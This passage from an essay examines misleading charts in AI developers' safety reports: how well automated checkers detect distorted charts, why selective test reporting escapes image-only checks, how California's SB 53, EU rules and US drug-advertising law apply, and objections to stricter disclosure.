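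The classifier's 72.8% accuracy is only slightly better than the roughly 69% a program would get by calling every chart misleading. GPT-4.1 did much better, but judging by its scores, it wrongly flagged nearly 40% of the sound charts. In a system card where ten of 100 charts mislead, the same error rates would produce about nine correct warnings and 35 false ones, and staff would probably soon start to ignore the warnings. Newer models may do better, and charts in system cards may be easier or harder to judge than those on a website for ugly graphics.

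The rule-based checker failed mainly because it couldn't read the axes of real charts. With the true axis data for the artificial charts, 99.7% of its warnings were correct, but it still caught only about half of the misleading charts because it has rules for just six of the 12 faults. Publishers have the axis data for their own charts, so the checker would be a good tool for them to run before publication. It has no rule for bars that don't match their numbers, like those on OpenAI's GPT-5 slide, but a publisher could easily add one.

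A checker that sees only the image cannot detect selection. Suppose another imaginary company ran just three tests and got the same results that model B got on its three best. It publishes a chart that is pixel-for-pixel identical to the one titled "Model B is safer". The new chart is fair because it includes every test the company ran, while the original is misleading. A checker that receives only the image has to give both charts the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. A more powerful model would have the same problem, because any estimate of how many tests companies usually run would apply equally to both charts.

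The argument also applies to merging when the image doesn't show the test settings, because two bars look the same whether the models used one harness or two. Simplification is a little easier to catch because a checker can notice missing error bars or item counts, though it can't work out how wide the error bars should have been.

The benchmark leaves out charts that break no design rule but mislead through incomplete data or a slanted title. A checker that also had the system card could look for some of these by listing the tests in each document and reporting which results the launch post omits. This would automate much of the audit described earlier.

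### What the law covers

A law could give publishers a reason to use these checks. Three legal texts come close to covering misleading AI charts, but each has a different gap.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable "frontier" models. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, according to ZwillGen. Because the law covers misleading statements as well as false ones, a developer could break it by publishing a misleading chart whose numbers are correct.

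The main limit is that the definition in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers only risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. An exaggerated coding chart would not qualify, and the imaginary company's chart of harmful requests, prompt injection and fabricated claims probably wouldn't either. A chart titled "No bioweapons risk" that left out three alarming biology tests might well qualify, but a court would still have to decide whether a chart is a statement and whether the omission was material. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the publisher's intent would matter in court even though it doesn't affect whether the chart misleads.

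An analysis for the California Legislature describes a civil penalty for large developers that make a prohibited statement, but someone has to discover the statement first. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the state Attorney General's suspicions. Of these, only a whistleblower may be able to expose selection, because the missing test may exist only in the company's own records.

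Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories whose models could pose systemic risks must send a detailed model report to the EU's AI Office. In it, they must explain how they ran and scored their tests and include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random choice is a good defence against a company showing only its favourite answers from a test.

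A misleading chart in a launch post would probably not breach the code, because the code doesn't mention distorted charts and launch posts are not part of the model report. A chart in the report itself could breach the code if it hid results the code requires. Separately, under the EU's AI Act, a company risks a fine if it gives the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Leaving out a test it was asked about could count as incomplete.

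The closest match to the four faults is much older and has nothing to do with AI. The US rule on prescription-drug advertising, 21 CFR 202.1, lists ways in which an advertisement is or may be misleading. They include:

- selecting information so that a drug appears safer than the evidence has shown (selection)
- pooling data from dissimilar studies to suggest a valid result (merging)
- using tables or graphs to distort differences or trends, for example by not labelling the axes (scale)
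- quoting an average without the range of variation around it (simplification)

If model B were a drug, the three-test chart would probably violate the item on selection. Regulators could adapt these four items for AI safety claims fairly easily, but they might not have the full test results to check those claims against. A drug company has to submit its trial results to the regulator before it can sell the drug, so the regulator can compare the advertisement with them. With AI, there may be nobody outside the company who has all the results.

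As of early October 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly penalised an AI company over a chart under SB 53 or the EU rules. Both are new, and the EU has only been able to fine these companies since August. The drug rule doesn't apply to AI models.

### Objections to stricter reporting

Adding detail could make system cards even less readable, and some already exceed 300 pages. McCaslin and colleagues say that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria, but two sentences on each of 20 criteria for 40 tests would come to 1,600 sentences. It makes more sense to put most of this detail in a database and print beside the chart only what could change a reader's conclusion. Starting the bars at zero or printing "50 items" under them adds almost nothing to the length.

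Safety is a better reason for leaving things out, since a sample question from a bioweapons test could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer remove the dangerous parts from the public report, show the full version to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but that is better than having to trust only the developer.

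The exception needs limits. According to ZwillGen, developers may redact their SB 53 transparency documents to protect trade secrets as well as public safety. A company could be tempted to call an embarrassing result a trade secret. The size of a test, its margin of error and where a chart's axis starts will rarely help anyone build a weapon. Danger can justify withholding a test's questions much more often than the fact that the test took place.

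The most serious objection to strict rules is that they may lead companies to publish less. One argument in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that any statement about catastrophic risk could turn out to be "misleading", so the safest policy is to avoid the subject. SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so they can't stay completely silent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card can meet this requirement. But a cautious legal department could still cut a long, frank discussion down to the minimum.

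Voluntary standards can also put companies that publish at a disadvantage. Reed and colleagues could score only companies that had published enough information, so they publicly counted omissions by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but not by companies that had published no report. Ghosh and colleagues try to avoid this problem by accepting incomplete records and giving no grades. The blank cells in these records may help more, if readers learn to treat them as a reason for doubt. A company that publishes a bad jailbreak result would then look more trustworthy than one that publishes nothing, so it would have less to gain from leaving the result out.
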